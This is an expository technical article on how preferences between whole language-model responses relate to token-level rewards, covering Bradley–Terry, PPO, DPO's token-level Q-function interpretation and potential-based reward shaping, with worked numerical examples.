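# Recovering token-level rewards from preferences over whole responses in language model training

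## What does a preference between two responses leave open?

Developers train language models partly on human preferences. A person reads two complete responses to the same prompt and picks the better one, and a training algorithm adjusts the model to make responses like the winner more likely. But the model writes one token (a word or a fragment of a word) at a time, and training has to raise or lower the probability of each token separately. Researchers have therefore tried to use these comparisons to recover token-level rewards, which measure how much each token added to or took away from the response's quality.

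Suppose a prompt asks for the three most common gases in Earth's atmosphere (an example adapted from *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, by Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023). Answer A reads, "The most common gas is nitrogen. The second is oxygen. The third is argon." Answer B is the same except that it ends with carbon dioxide, which is wrong. An annotator prefers A. The label records only that A is the better answer, not that B's error is in its last sentence.

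Comparing these two answers is enough to find the fault by elimination, but ordinary pairs rarely allow that. Two responses that a model generates independently tend to differ in wording almost throughout. The preferred response may also contain errors, and most of the rejected one may be fine.

### Text generation as a sequence of decisions

Reinforcement learning, the study of how programs learn from rewards for their actions, provides a formal setting for assigning credit to single tokens. In the token-level decision process, the state $s_t$ is the prompt $x$ plus the tokens so far, the action $a_t$ is the next token $y_t$, and appending that token gives the next state. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each possible action in each state, which is what a language model computes. The number of decisions in a response is the horizon, $H$. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a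 survey of credit assignment for language models, Zhang (2026) puts it at about 500 tokens for easy school mathematics and at more than 30,000 for some hard competition problems. Appending a token always has the same result, so the learner knows how each action changes the state but doesn't know the reward.

The usual link between rewards and human choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each response a total reward $r(x,y)$ and makes the probability of preferring one response a function of the difference:

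$$P(y^1 \succ y^2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y^1) - r(x,y^2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) compares the preference model to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. If answer A has a reward of 3 and answer B has a reward of 1, the model predicts that annotators choose A about 88% of the time. Adding 10 to both rewards doesn't change this prediction, because it depends only on the difference between them.

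That 2017 paper asked people to compare short clips of behaviour and took the reward of a clip to be the sum of the rewards at its steps. Zhong, Shan and colleagues (2024), in *DPO Meets PPO*, write the same model for text, with one reward per token:

$$P(y^1 \succ y^2 \mid x) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{t} r(s^1_t,a^1_t) - \sum_{t} r(s^2_t,a^2_t)\Big).$$

Comparing the two gas answers reveals little about the reward for each token. Both answers contain the same tokens in the same states up to the words "The third is", so those rewards cancel, and the rewards after that point must differ by 2 in total. A chemist would assign the whole difference to the name of the gas, but assigning it to the full stop that follows would give the same predicted probability of 88%.

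### From comparisons to a trained model

The classical pipeline starts from a model already trained on example responses, which becomes the reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Annotators compare responses, and developers fit a reward model $r_\phi(x,y)$, usually a language model that outputs a single number, by minimising $-\log \sigma(r_\phi(x,y^w) - r_\phi(x,y^l))$ over pairs of a winner $y^w$ and a loser $y^l$. For OpenAI's InstructGPT models, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), annotators ranked four to nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, so each ranking yielded 6 to 36 pairs.

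In the last stage the model generates new responses, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm PPO (proximal policy optimization) updates the policy. The score is a terminal reward: the pipeline pays it at the last token. Alongside it runs a penalty, at every token, for leaving the reference policy. Zhong and colleagues give the reward that common implementations of PPO use, which in the present notation is

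$$r_t = \begin{cases} -\beta \log \dfrac{\pi(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)} & \text{if } t < H,\\[2ex] r_\phi(x,y) - \beta \log \dfrac{\pi(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)} & \text{if } t = H. \end{cases}$$

The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, which keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate. One can also treat the whole response as a single decision with a single penalty. Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025) note in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* that this is equivalent to treating each token as a decision with its own penalty, as long as later rewards count as much as earlier ones, which is the normal choice for language models. The total reward is the same either way, but when it is split across tokens, human judgment affects only the reward at the last token. The immediate reward at each earlier token depends only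 on how far the policy has drifted from the reference.

PPO tries to spread that judgment back over the individual tokens. A second network, the value model, predicts from each unfinished response how much reward is still to come. PPO compares these predictions with what followed to estimate whether each token raised the expected reward. It then makes the tokens with positive estimates more likely, while limiting how far one update can move the policy. The classical pipeline thus already assigns credit token by token, but its accuracy depends on the value model's predictions. According to Zhang, it is still disputed how good those predictions are.

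Simpler algorithms leave out the value model. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the simplest version, which multiplies every token's update by the same number, the response's score minus a baseline. If answer B scores below the baseline, this update makes the correct "nitrogen" less likely along with the false "carbon dioxide". Other responses that mention nitrogen and score well will make it more likely again, so the error tends to average out, but only over many responses.

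A reward model may hold more detail than its single score shows. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), annotators made minimal edits to improve summaries. The larger of two reward models scored the edited version higher 82.8% of the time, and a separate group of people preferred it 84.1% of the time. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the same model scored the original higher 97.2% of the time. The model had learned only from comparisons of whole summaries, yet small factual changes affected its score. Any method for recovering token rewards depends on this sensitivity, but these results do not show that a method can find the word at fault in a response without a corrected version for comparison.

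Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced, trains on the same pairs with one loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(m_\theta(y^w) - m_\theta(y^l)\big)\big], \qquad m_\theta(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

Here $m_\theta(y)$ is the log-ratio of a response, which is $\beta$ times the logarithm of how many times more likely the trained model makes the response than the reference policy does. For any reward on whole responses, the best policy under the penalty has a known formula, and solving it for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$, where $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt. Both responses in a pair share a prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels in the Bradley–Terry difference,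 and training can fit the policy directly to the labels, using the log-ratio in place of the reward model's score. The derivation treats a response as one decision, but its log-ratio is also a sum of token log-ratios, $\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)}$, and the token-level reading of DPO starts from that sum.

### Value, Q-function and advantage

Three quantities describe what a token is worth when its consequences arrive later. The soft value $V(s)$ is the reward that the best policy can expect from state $s$ onward, after subtracting the penalty for leaving the reference policy. The soft Q-function $Q(s,a)$ is the same expectation once the policy has chosen token $a$:

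$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + V(s'), \qquad V(s) = \beta \log \sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\, e^{Q(s,a)/\beta},$$

where $s'$ is $s$ with $a$ appended, $r$ is the reward without the penalty, and $V$ is zero once the response has ended. The advantage is the difference, $A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$. It measures how much better or worse the prospects are with this token than they were just before it. (This is the convention of Brown and colleagues. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, count $\beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}$ as part of $Q$, which changes the formulas but not the best policy.) PPO estimates the corresponding quantities for its current policy rather than for the best one.

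Suppose that $\beta = 1$ and that, after "The third is", the reference policy continues with "argon" 40% of the time and "carbon" 60% of the time. Either word determines the rest of the answer. The finished answers score 3 and 1, so $Q$ is 3 for "argon" and 1 for "carbon". The value of the state before this choice is $\log(0.4\,e^3 + 0.6\,e^1) \approx 2.27$, which gives "argon" an advantage of about $+0.73$ and "carbon" one of about $-1.27$. The best policy picks "argon" 83% of the time. Its average score is 2.66 and its penalty is 0.39, and the difference equals the state's value of 2.27.

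The reward could instead come after each sentence, with 1 for each true sentence and $-1$ for the false one. At the same state, the rewards for the first two sentences have already arrived, so the two $Q$ values fall to 1 and $-1$ and the state's value falls to 0.27. Both advantages stay the same. If the learner had these functions, the timing of the reward would make no difference. In practice it has to estimate them from samples, and a reward that arrives right after its cause can make the estimation easier.

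### Three kinds of feedback and two costs

The gas answers can receive feedback in three forms, if each sentence counts as a step.

| Feedback | For answers A and B | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Preference between responses | A is better | Both totals, the size of the difference, and the division among steps |
| One number per response | A: 3; B: 1 | The division among steps |
| One number per step | A: 1, 1, 1; B: 1, 1, −1 | Only the division among the tokens of a sentence |

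Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, formally define the second kind, a number for the whole response, as the sum of the true rewards of its steps, and the third, step-level feedback, as a list of those rewards. In practice, step-level feedback is often cruder. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), people marked each step of a mathematical solution as positive, negative or neutral, and the researchers used the marks only up to the first mistake. If a solution is correct, every step is right and such marks add nothing to a label on the whole, but if it is wrong, they also show where the first mistake is. A process reward model scores each step, but that alone does not make it step-level feedback, because developers may have trained it only on labels for complete responses.

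Whether recovered token rewards narrow the gap to real step-level scores depends on how one measures the gap. One measure is the number of human labels needed. By this measure, recovered rewards narrow the gap if a policy trained on a given number of comparisons comes closer in quality to one trained on step-level scores for the same number of responses, or if it matches that policy with fewer extra comparisons. Jia and colleagues contribute to the theory of how much more data the coarser labels require.

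Labels also differ in how much work they take. Wu and colleagues found that a worker needed about six minutes per question either to mark the errors in one response or to compare four responses in all six pairings. Lightman and colleagues collected 800,000 step labels on 75,000 mathematics solutions, more than ten per solution, and *ScalePRM* (2025) stresses that this effort covered just 12,000 problems. Programs can produce step labels with less human work, but the usual automatic methods need the correct final answer, which an open-ended request does not have.

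The second measure is how many responses the policy must generate, and the reward model must score, before the policy reaches a given quality, with the human labels held fixed. A recovered reward narrows the gap if it lowers that number from what a terminal reward requires towards what true step rewards would require. This stage of training used 256,000 generated responses for InstructGPT and took about 320 GPU-days for the larger summarisation model of 2020. DPO skips this stage because it trains on a fixed set of pairs.

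An experiment by Wu and colleagues suggests that finer-grained rewards can improve training. They trained GPT-2 to write less toxic text, using scores from an automatic toxicity detector. One version received a single score for the whole output, while the other received a score after every sentence for how much that sentence had changed the toxicity. With sentence-level scores, toxicity fell in fewer training steps and ended lower, at 0.081 against 0.130, although the detector had to run more often per response. The detector could judge unfinished text directly, which a reward model fitted to whole responses may not be able to do.

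A method can reduce the number of human labels needed without reducing the number of generated responses, or the reverse. Splitting a fitted reward model's score among tokens adds no human judgments, so it can only reduce the number of responses needed. To reduce the number of labels, a method has to learn more from each comparison, for instance by giving a low reward to the same false claim about carbon dioxide in responses that no annotator has compared.

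## In what sense does DPO learn a token-level Q-function?

The original derivation of DPO treats a response as one decision, so its Q-function is the reward for the whole response and doesn't give values for individual tokens. Rafailov and colleagues therefore derived DPO again in the token-level decision process, which PPO already uses. They obtained the same loss, but in this derivation the token log-ratio equals the token's soft advantage under the optimal policy.

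The result concerns the best policy for a given reward, and its proof takes a few lines of algebra. The proof does not show whether a model trained on a finite set of comparisons comes close to that policy.

### The derivation

Write $\bar Q(s,a) = Q(s,a) + \beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)$ for the Q-function in the convention of Rafailov and colleagues, which leaves the soft value $V$ unchanged. The best policy is then a softmax of $\bar Q$, which means that it exponentiates the values and rescales them to sum to one:

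$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = e^{(\bar Q(s,a) - V(s))/\beta}, \qquad V(s) = \beta \log \sum_a e^{\bar Q(s,a)/\beta}.$$

This is because, in each state $s$, the policy $\pi$ should maximise the average of $\bar Q(s,a) - \beta \log \pi(a \mid s)$. Replacing $\bar Q(s,a)$ by $V(s) + \beta \log \pi^*(a \mid s)$ turns this average into $V(s)$ minus $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from $\pi$ to $\pi^*$. The divergence measures how far apart two distributions are and is zero only when they are equal, so the best choice is $\pi = \pi^*$. A language model also computes its probabilities as a softmax of raw scores, called logits, so its logits multiplied by $\beta$ can serve as $\bar Q$.

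This formula links the policy to total future reward but not to the reward for a single token. The Bellman equation, which relates the value of one step to the value of the next, supplies the missing link:

$$\bar Q(s_t,a_t) = r(s_t,a_t) + \beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t) + V(s_{t+1}),$$

with $V(s_{H+1}) = 0$ because the response is over. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(s_t,a_t) = \bar Q(s_t,a_t) - \beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t) - V(s_{t+1}).$$

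By the softmax formula, $\bar Q(s_t,a_t) = \beta \log \pi^*(a_t \mid s_t) + V(s_t)$. Substituting this and rearranging yields the identity on which the token-level reading of DPO rests:

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} = r(s_t,a_t) + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

The token log-ratio is the token's own reward plus the change in value it produces, $V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$. Since $r(s_t,a_t) + V(s_{t+1})$ is $Q(s_t,a_t)$, this sum is the advantage $A(s_t,a_t)$.

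Adding up the identity over a response makes almost all the values cancel. Each $V(s_{t+1})$ appears once with a plus sign and once, at the next token, with a minus sign. Only the two ends survive, and the value at the far end is zero:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{H} r(s_t,a_t) = V(s_1) + \sum_{t=1}^{H} \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)}.$$

The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two such totals. Both responses start from the same prompt, so $V(s_1)$ drops out:

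$$P(y^1 \succ y^2 \mid x) = \sigma\Big(\sum_t \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a^1_t \mid s^1_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^1_t \mid s^1_t)} - \sum_t \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a^2_t \mid s^2_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^2_t \mid s^2_t)}\Big).$$

Each sum is a whole-response log-ratio, so replacing $\pi^*$ with the trainable policy and maximising the likelihood of the labels gives exactly the 2023 DPO loss. The value of the prompt, $V(s_1)$, replaces $\beta \log Z(x)$, and the two are equal. Mei, Goshvadi and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, repeat the derivation and point out that the token-level version requires no change to the DPO algorithm.

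### A two-token example

Suppose a vocabulary has two tokens, a and b, and every response is two tokens long. The reference policy is uniform and $\beta = 1$. The reward, given only at the end, is $\ln 6$ for aa, $\ln 2$ for ab, and 0 for ba and bb. The best policy weights each response by the exponential of its reward, so the weights are 6, 2, 1 and 1, and the probabilities are 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1.

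The same weights give the values. At the prompt, the four equally likely responses have an average weight of 2.5, so $V = \ln 2.5 \approx 0.916$. If the first token is *a*, the two continuations have weights 6 and 2, which average 4, so $V = \ln 4 \approx 1.386$. If the first token is *b*, both continuations have weight 1, so $V = 0$.

| Token | Probability, reference → best | Reward $r$ | Change in $V$ | Token log-ratio |
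|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, first | 0.5 → 0.8 | 0 | +0.470 | +0.470 |
| b, first | 0.5 → 0.2 | 0 | −0.916 | −0.916 |
| a, after a | 0.5 → 0.75 | 1.792 | −1.386 | +0.405 |
| b, after a | 0.5 → 0.25 | 0.693 | −1.386 | −0.693 |
| a or b, after b | 0.5 → 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first a scores $\ln 1.6 \approx 0.47$ although it earns no reward, because both of the good responses begin with it. The two scores of aa add up to 0.875, which is $\ln 6 - \ln 2.5$, its reward minus the value of the prompt. The same value is subtracted from the rewards of the other three responses, so the predicted preferences don't change. For example, annotators choose aa over ab 75% of the time whether this is computed from the rewards or the log-ratios.

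A token's log-ratio can differ from its reward even in sign. The b in ab receives a reward of 0.693 but a score of −0.693, because the alternative at that point, a second a, would have received a larger reward. The log-ratio compares a token with the others that the reference policy might have written in the same place. The scores in any one state therefore cannot all be positive, because the average of $\exp(\text{score}/\beta)$, weighted by the reference probabilities, must be exactly 1. For the first token here, that average is 0.5 × 1.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 1.

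### Rewards, Q-functions and advantages

Rafailov and colleagues show in Lemma 1 that, in the token-level process, each reward function has exactly one optimal Q-function, and each Q-function is optimal for exactly one reward function.

The proof works backwards from the ends of responses. If two different rewards had the same Q-function, there would be a token where they differ but after which they agree everywhere. The next state would then have the same value under both rewards, so the Q-values at that token would differ, a contradiction. In the other direction, the inverted Bellman equation turns any function $\bar Q$ into a reward. The argument requires a process that never returns to an earlier state, which holds for text generation because each token makes the text longer. General decision processes can revisit states, so the standard guarantee of a unique solution requires discounting,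 which makes later rewards count for less.

*Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* (Blondel, Sander and colleagues, 2025) derives the same correspondence from the chain rule of probability rather than from reinforcement learning. The chain rule splits the probability of a sequence into next-token probabilities, and the soft Bellman equation follows. Reading rewards off a model's logits takes time proportional to the length of the sequence, but computing the logits from a given reward requires summing over every possible continuation, which takes time exponential in the length. So although the correspondence is exact, it is infeasible to compute the best policy directly from it, and the model still has to learn from examples.

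Lemma 1 implies that any language model is the optimal Q-function for some reward. The implied reward need not be sensible, and it depends on more than the model's behaviour. For example, adding 5 to both logits after the first a does not change any probabilities, but it lowers the implied reward of the first a by 5 and raises the implied reward of each token that can follow it by 5. The DPO loss depends only on probabilities, so it cannot distinguish between these rewards. The probabilities do determine the advantage. The subtitle of the 2024 paper, "Your Language Model is Secretly a Q-Function", is slightly too strong in this respect, because DPO's optimum determines the Q-function only up to a shift in each state.

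Theorem 1 of the same paper shows that DPO can represent any human preferences that follow the token-level Bradley–Terry model, or its extension to rankings of several responses (the Plackett–Luce model), even though it can only express token rewards of the form $\beta \log \pi(a \mid s) - \beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)$. For any token reward $r$, the $\beta$-scaled log-ratios of its best policy differ from $r$ only by $V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$, which is an instance of potential-based shaping. Andrew Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that such a change preserves the best policy. Rafailov and colleagues add that it also preserves every predicted preference, because it subtracts the same number from the total reward of each response being compared.

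Hence, for any preference distribution that a token reward can produce, there is a policy whose token log-ratios produce the same distribution. The theorem does not imply that these log-ratios equal the reward the annotator actually used. In the example they differ from it, and other token rewards would also produce the same preferences.

### When the derivation holds

The $V(s_1)$ terms cancel only if both responses answer the same prompt. If one response answered an easy question and the other a hard one, their values of $V(s_1)$ would differ, and the difference would remain in the formula.

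The responses must also be complete. If an annotator compares fragments, the value at the end of each fragment is no longer zero. In the two-token example, consider the one-token fragments a and b. Neither has earned any reward yet, so the Bradley–Terry model on rewards predicts an even split. With the log-ratios instead (0.470 for a and −0.916 for b), the model predicts that annotators choose a over b 80% of the time. Either prediction could be right, depending on whether people judge a fragment by what it has achieved so far or by what they expect to follow.

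Finally, the current state and the chosen token must fully determine the next state. If transitions are random, the Bellman equation contains the average value over possible next states, but a response passes through only one of them. The values then no longer cancel, leaving a remainder that depends on which states happened to occur. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Exploratory Preference Optimization* that the DPO objective is unsuitable for such processes without further changes.

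Plain text generation satisfies this last condition, but a model that uses tools may not. Suppose a model's only option is to call a search tool, which returns a useful page half the time. The policy and the reference policy both give the call probability 1, so its log-ratio is zero whichever page comes back. Annotators will still prefer the answers that drew on the useful page, and no choice of policy can represent that preference. Yifan Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, gives a formal counterexample that also has only one action, and notes that tools cause no problem when the history fully determines their output. Rafailov and colleagues propose DPO for agents that browse the web and receive feedback on the final answer. The theory covers that proposal only to the extent that the web's responses are predictable.

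### Where the idea came from

Before DPO, Garg and colleagues solved the Bellman equation for the reward in IQ-Learn, a method for imitating an expert from demonstrations. For a fixed policy, each Q-function corresponds to one reward, so a program can learn the Q-function alone and compute the reward from it.

Hejna and Sadigh (2023), in *Inverse Preference Learning*, applied the same step to preferences between short clips of behaviour in control and robotics tasks. They write the reward as $r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[V(s')]$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and substitute it into the Bradley–Terry model. This lets them train the Q-function directly on the preference labels, without a reward network. On benchmarks with human preference labels, the method was competitive with approaches that used transformer reward models.

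The method still had to alternate between fitting the labels and improving the policy by ordinary reinforcement learning. It also needed an extra term to keep the implied rewards small. Adding a constant to every reward changes the Q-function but not the predicted preference between clips of equal length, so without this term the Q-function could keep growing. The token-level derivation of DPO avoids both problems. A softmax over a finite vocabulary turns the Q-function directly into the best policy, and the constant is fixed because probabilities must sum to one. When there is only one decision, Hejna and Sadigh's method reduces to DPO, which other researchers were developing at the same time.

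Contrastive preference learning, by Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, assumes that annotators judge a clip by its regret, meaning how far its choices fall short of the best ones, instead of by its reward. The preference model then contains advantages instead of rewards. Since advantages are logarithms of the best policy's probabilities, the policy can be fitted to the labels directly, without a reinforcement learning loop. This works for decision processes in general. For complete responses to one prompt, the regret model and the reward model predict the same preferences, because the total advantage of a response is its total reward minus $V(s_1)$. But for the fragments a and b above, the reward model predicts 50% and the regret model predicts 80%.

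Rafailov and colleagues showed that the correspondence between rewards and Q-functions still holds without discounting when the process is text generation. They also showed that the simple DPO loss, already in wide use, was an instance of this correspondence.

### Does training reach the optimum?

Everything so far describes the exact best policy. Xie and colleagues generalise the telescoping sum to policies that are not optimal. Take any function $f(s,a)$, let $V_f$ be the soft value computed from it, and let $\pi_f$ be the policy that would be best if $f$ were the true Q-function. Then for every complete response,

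$$\beta \log \frac{\pi_f(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = r(x,y) - V_f(s_1) + \sum_{t=1}^{H} \big[f(s_t,a_t) - r(s_t,a_t) - V_f(s_{t+1})\big].$$

The terms in brackets are Bellman errors, which measure how badly $f$ violates the Bellman equation at each token. They are all zero when $f$ is the optimal Q-function. Fitting the preferences pushes their sum towards a constant for each prompt, which is why Xie and colleagues describe DPO as an implicit approximation of the optimal Q-function.

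The labels constrain only the sum over a response, however. If a model fitted every possible response exactly, this would be enough, since the probabilities of whole responses determine the probability of each token. With gaps in the data it isn't. Return to the two-token example and suppose that the dataset compares only aa with ba, many times over, and that aa wins six times out of seven, as the rewards predict. Here are two policies that fit these data perfectly:

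| Policy | Scores of aa | Scores of ba | Predicted preference for aa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with a 6/7 of the time, then chooses evenly | +0.54, 0 | −1.25, 0 | 86% |
| Chooses the first token evenly, then writes a 96% of the time after a and 16% after b | 0, +0.65 | 0, −1.14 | 86% |

One policy gives all the credit to the first token and the other gives it all to the second. The true optimum splits the credit, but its loss is no lower. The solution that training finds depends on how the network generalises from other comparisons. If the data contain just one label for the pair, even the total credit is undetermined, because the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two responses grows.

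*On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang) states the conditions for a closely related method, which fits log-ratios to numeric rewards instead of preferences. The log-ratio equals the soft advantage if the data cover every feasible response, the model can represent the best policy, and the fit is exact. Zhang adds that the theorem concerns "an exact fit, not the outcome of neural optimization", and that the log-ratios of a half-trained policy need not satisfy the Bellman equation for the intended reward. In practice, no dataset can cover every response, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{94}$ texts of just 20 tokens.

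Poor coverage can make DPO fail even when a response is a single action, so that there is no credit to divide among tokens. Xie and colleagues construct a problem with one choice between two actions, where the reference policy rarely takes the better one. They study online DPO, which collects new comparisons between the current policy's own responses as it trains. For small $\beta$, there is a constant probability that the policy stays clearly worse than the best one until the number of rounds exceeds $\tfrac{1}{2}e^{1/(8\beta)}$, which is about 134,000 at $\beta = 0.01$. The policy almost never tries the better action, so no label ever favours it. The same conclusion holds for ordinary DPO on a fixed dataset.

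Their remedy, XPO, adds a term to the loss that lowers the probability of responses already sampled from the reference policy, which encourages the model to try others. They prove that, with this term, the number of comparisons needed grows only polynomially with a measure of how hard it is for one dataset to cover the possible policies. The proof assumes that the model can represent the best policy and that no response's log-ratio is too extreme. The bound still grows exponentially with the range of the rewards, and they attribute this growth to the Bradley–Terry model itself.

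A guarantee of this kind constrains token scores indirectly, by bounding the shortfall in the penalised reward. That shortfall equals $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the trained policy to the best one. If it is small enough, the token probabilities must be close to their ideal values, on average over the responses that the trained policy writes. The guarantee barely constrains the probabilities of tokens that this policy rarely writes. Using the log-ratios to find mistakes in other people's text, or in a weaker model's, requires accuracy on those tokens.

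### Why log-ratios tend to fall

The token-level view does explain one puzzling observation about training. DPO is supposed to favour the preferred responses, yet researchers had noticed that it often makes them less likely, along with the rejected ones. Rafailov and colleagues point to the average log-ratio over tokens drawn from the reference policy:

$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid s)}\left[\beta \log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)}\right] = -\beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid s) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid s)\big).$$

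This average is zero at the start of training, when the two policies are equal, and negative as soon as they differ. For the first token of the example, it is the mean of 0.470 and −0.916, or about −0.22. Developers commonly train the reference policy on the preferred responses, which makes those responses resemble its own samples. Their log-ratios should then fall on average too. In the paper's experiments, the log-ratios of both preferred and rejected responses fell after this training, while the gap between them widened. Without this training, the log-ratios of the preferred responses stayed above zero. A mildly negative score is therefore normal for a token that the reference policy would have written anyway.

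### Searching with a DPO model

If a DPO model's probabilities contain a Q-function, they should be useful for planning. Several systems improve a language model's answers by searching over possible continuations with the help of a separate value model. Such a search looks for the tokens that maximise the reward so far, plus the reference term, plus the value of the state reached. By the log-ratio identity, for any number of tokens $k$,

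$$\sum_{t=1}^{k} \big[r(s_t,a_t) + \beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)\big] + V(s_{k+1}) = V(s_1) + \sum_{t=1}^{k} \beta \log \pi^*(a_t \mid s_t).$$

The prompt is fixed, so $V(s_1)$ is a constant. Searching for the best continuation is therefore the same as searching for the most likely one under the optimal policy, so the search needs no value model.

Rafailov and colleagues tested this with beam search, which extends several candidate texts ("beams") in parallel and keeps the most likely ones at each step. They trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, with DPO to summarise Reddit posts, at three values of $\beta$. GPT-4 compared the model's summaries with the human-preferred summaries for 256 held-out posts. Using five beams instead of one raised the win rate by 10–15%, which they describe as comparable to published gains from search with a trained value function. With more than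 five beams, the summaries became much longer and the win rate fell, even though GPT-4 tends to favour longer texts as a judge.

The gain from five beams fits the theory but is modest evidence for it. The paper compares beam widths on DPO-trained models. To attribute the gain to a learned Q-function, we would also want to know how much beam search helps the reference model, since choosing likelier text may improve summaries for other reasons. The decline with wider beams is evidence against the theory, because with the exact best policy, a more thorough search should find continuations that do at least as well on the left-hand side of the equation. The researchers interpret the decline as over-optimisation, meaning that a thorough search finds responses that the model scores too highly. If so, the learned function is informative near the text that the model usually writes but unreliable further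 away. The experiment also measures only the quality of finished summaries, not whether the score of any particular token is right. For token scores, the paper offers only a qualitative look at a few coloured examples.

### Later uses of the identity

Lemma 1 applies to any language model, so researchers have asked what reward is implicit in a model trained without preference labels. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a proof that the logits of a model trained on next-token prediction are the optimal Q-function for a particular form of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from demonstrations. The proof assumes that the training text is close to what an expert would write. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) derives the corresponding identity for a model fine-tuned on demonstrations. With $\beta = 1$ and no reference policy, the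 identity is $\log \pi(a_t \mid s_t) = r(s_t,a_t) + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$. In *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024) start from inverse soft Q-learning and rewrite it as ordinary next-token training plus a term that keeps the values of successive states consistent.

If a token's reward is its log-probability under a trained model, with no reference policy, the most predictable token at each step gets the highest reward. *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* (2026) calls the resulting degeneration a triviality bias and corrects for it by combining a specialist model with a generalist one. DPO's log-ratio already includes a similar comparison, between the trained policy and the reference policy, so a token that is equally likely under both scores zero, however high its probability.

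Other work treats the log-ratio of a DPO-trained model as an advantage. *2D-DPO* (Li, He and colleagues, 2024) multiplies the token log-ratios in each sentence by a score for that sentence, citing the equality between log-ratio and optimal advantage as justification. Zhong and colleagues use log-ratios from a DPO model as token rewards for PPO. Methods like these apply an identity about the optimal policy to whatever policy training has produced, so their success depends on how the network generalizes beyond its training data.

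## Do preferences over whole responses determine the token rewards?

Preferences over whole responses don't determine the token rewards. Even if annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly and compare every pair of responses to a prompt any number of times, their labels determine the total reward of each response, up to one constant for the prompt, but not how the total divides among the tokens. In any response of two or more tokens, any single token could have any reward. However, the totals, $\beta$ and the reference policy together determine the best policy, and therefore every token log-ratio.

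### Potential-based shaping

A potential $\Phi(s)$ assigns a number to each state and is zero once the response has ended. Potential-based shaping turns a reward $r$ into

$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + \Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $s'$ is $s$ with $a$ appended. A token earns a bonus if it leads to a state with a higher potential and pays a charge if the potential falls. Over a whole response these amounts telescope to $-\Phi(s_1)$, where $s_1$ is the prompt. Every response to the prompt gains or loses the same amount, so no policy improves relative to another.

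Ng, Harada and Russell proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999) that shaping preserves the best policy in decision processes generally, including those with random transitions. They also proved that, without further assumptions about the process, any other change to the reward except rescaling can lead to a worse policy. The lecture notes *Reward Shaping* trace a similar result to Porteus in 1975. The notes show that shaping lowers both $Q$ and $V$ in a state by $\Phi(s)$, so the advantage $Q - V$ stays the same. The soft versions of $Q$ and $V$ shift in the same way, because the penalty for leaving the reference policy doesn't involve $\Phi$.

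Training can easily violate the theorem's conditions. *Length Value Model* (2026) proposes using a learned model of response length as the potential, and notes that the guarantee holds only if the potential stays fixed while the policy trains. If later rewards are discounted, the shaping term must use the same discount.

### Equal totals leave only shaping

Suppose two token rewards $r$ and $r'$ give the same total to every complete response to a prompt, and let $d = r' - r$. For any state $s$, let $\Phi(s)$ be the sum of $d$ over the tokens that lead from the prompt to $s$. This sum is well defined because only one sequence of tokens leads to each state. Appending a token $a$ to $s$ gives a new state $s'$ and adds $d(s,a)$ to the sum, so $d(s,a) = \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, which is the shaping formula. At the end of a response, $\Phi$ is the difference between the two totals, which is zero by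 assumption. The two rewards therefore differ only by a shaping term.

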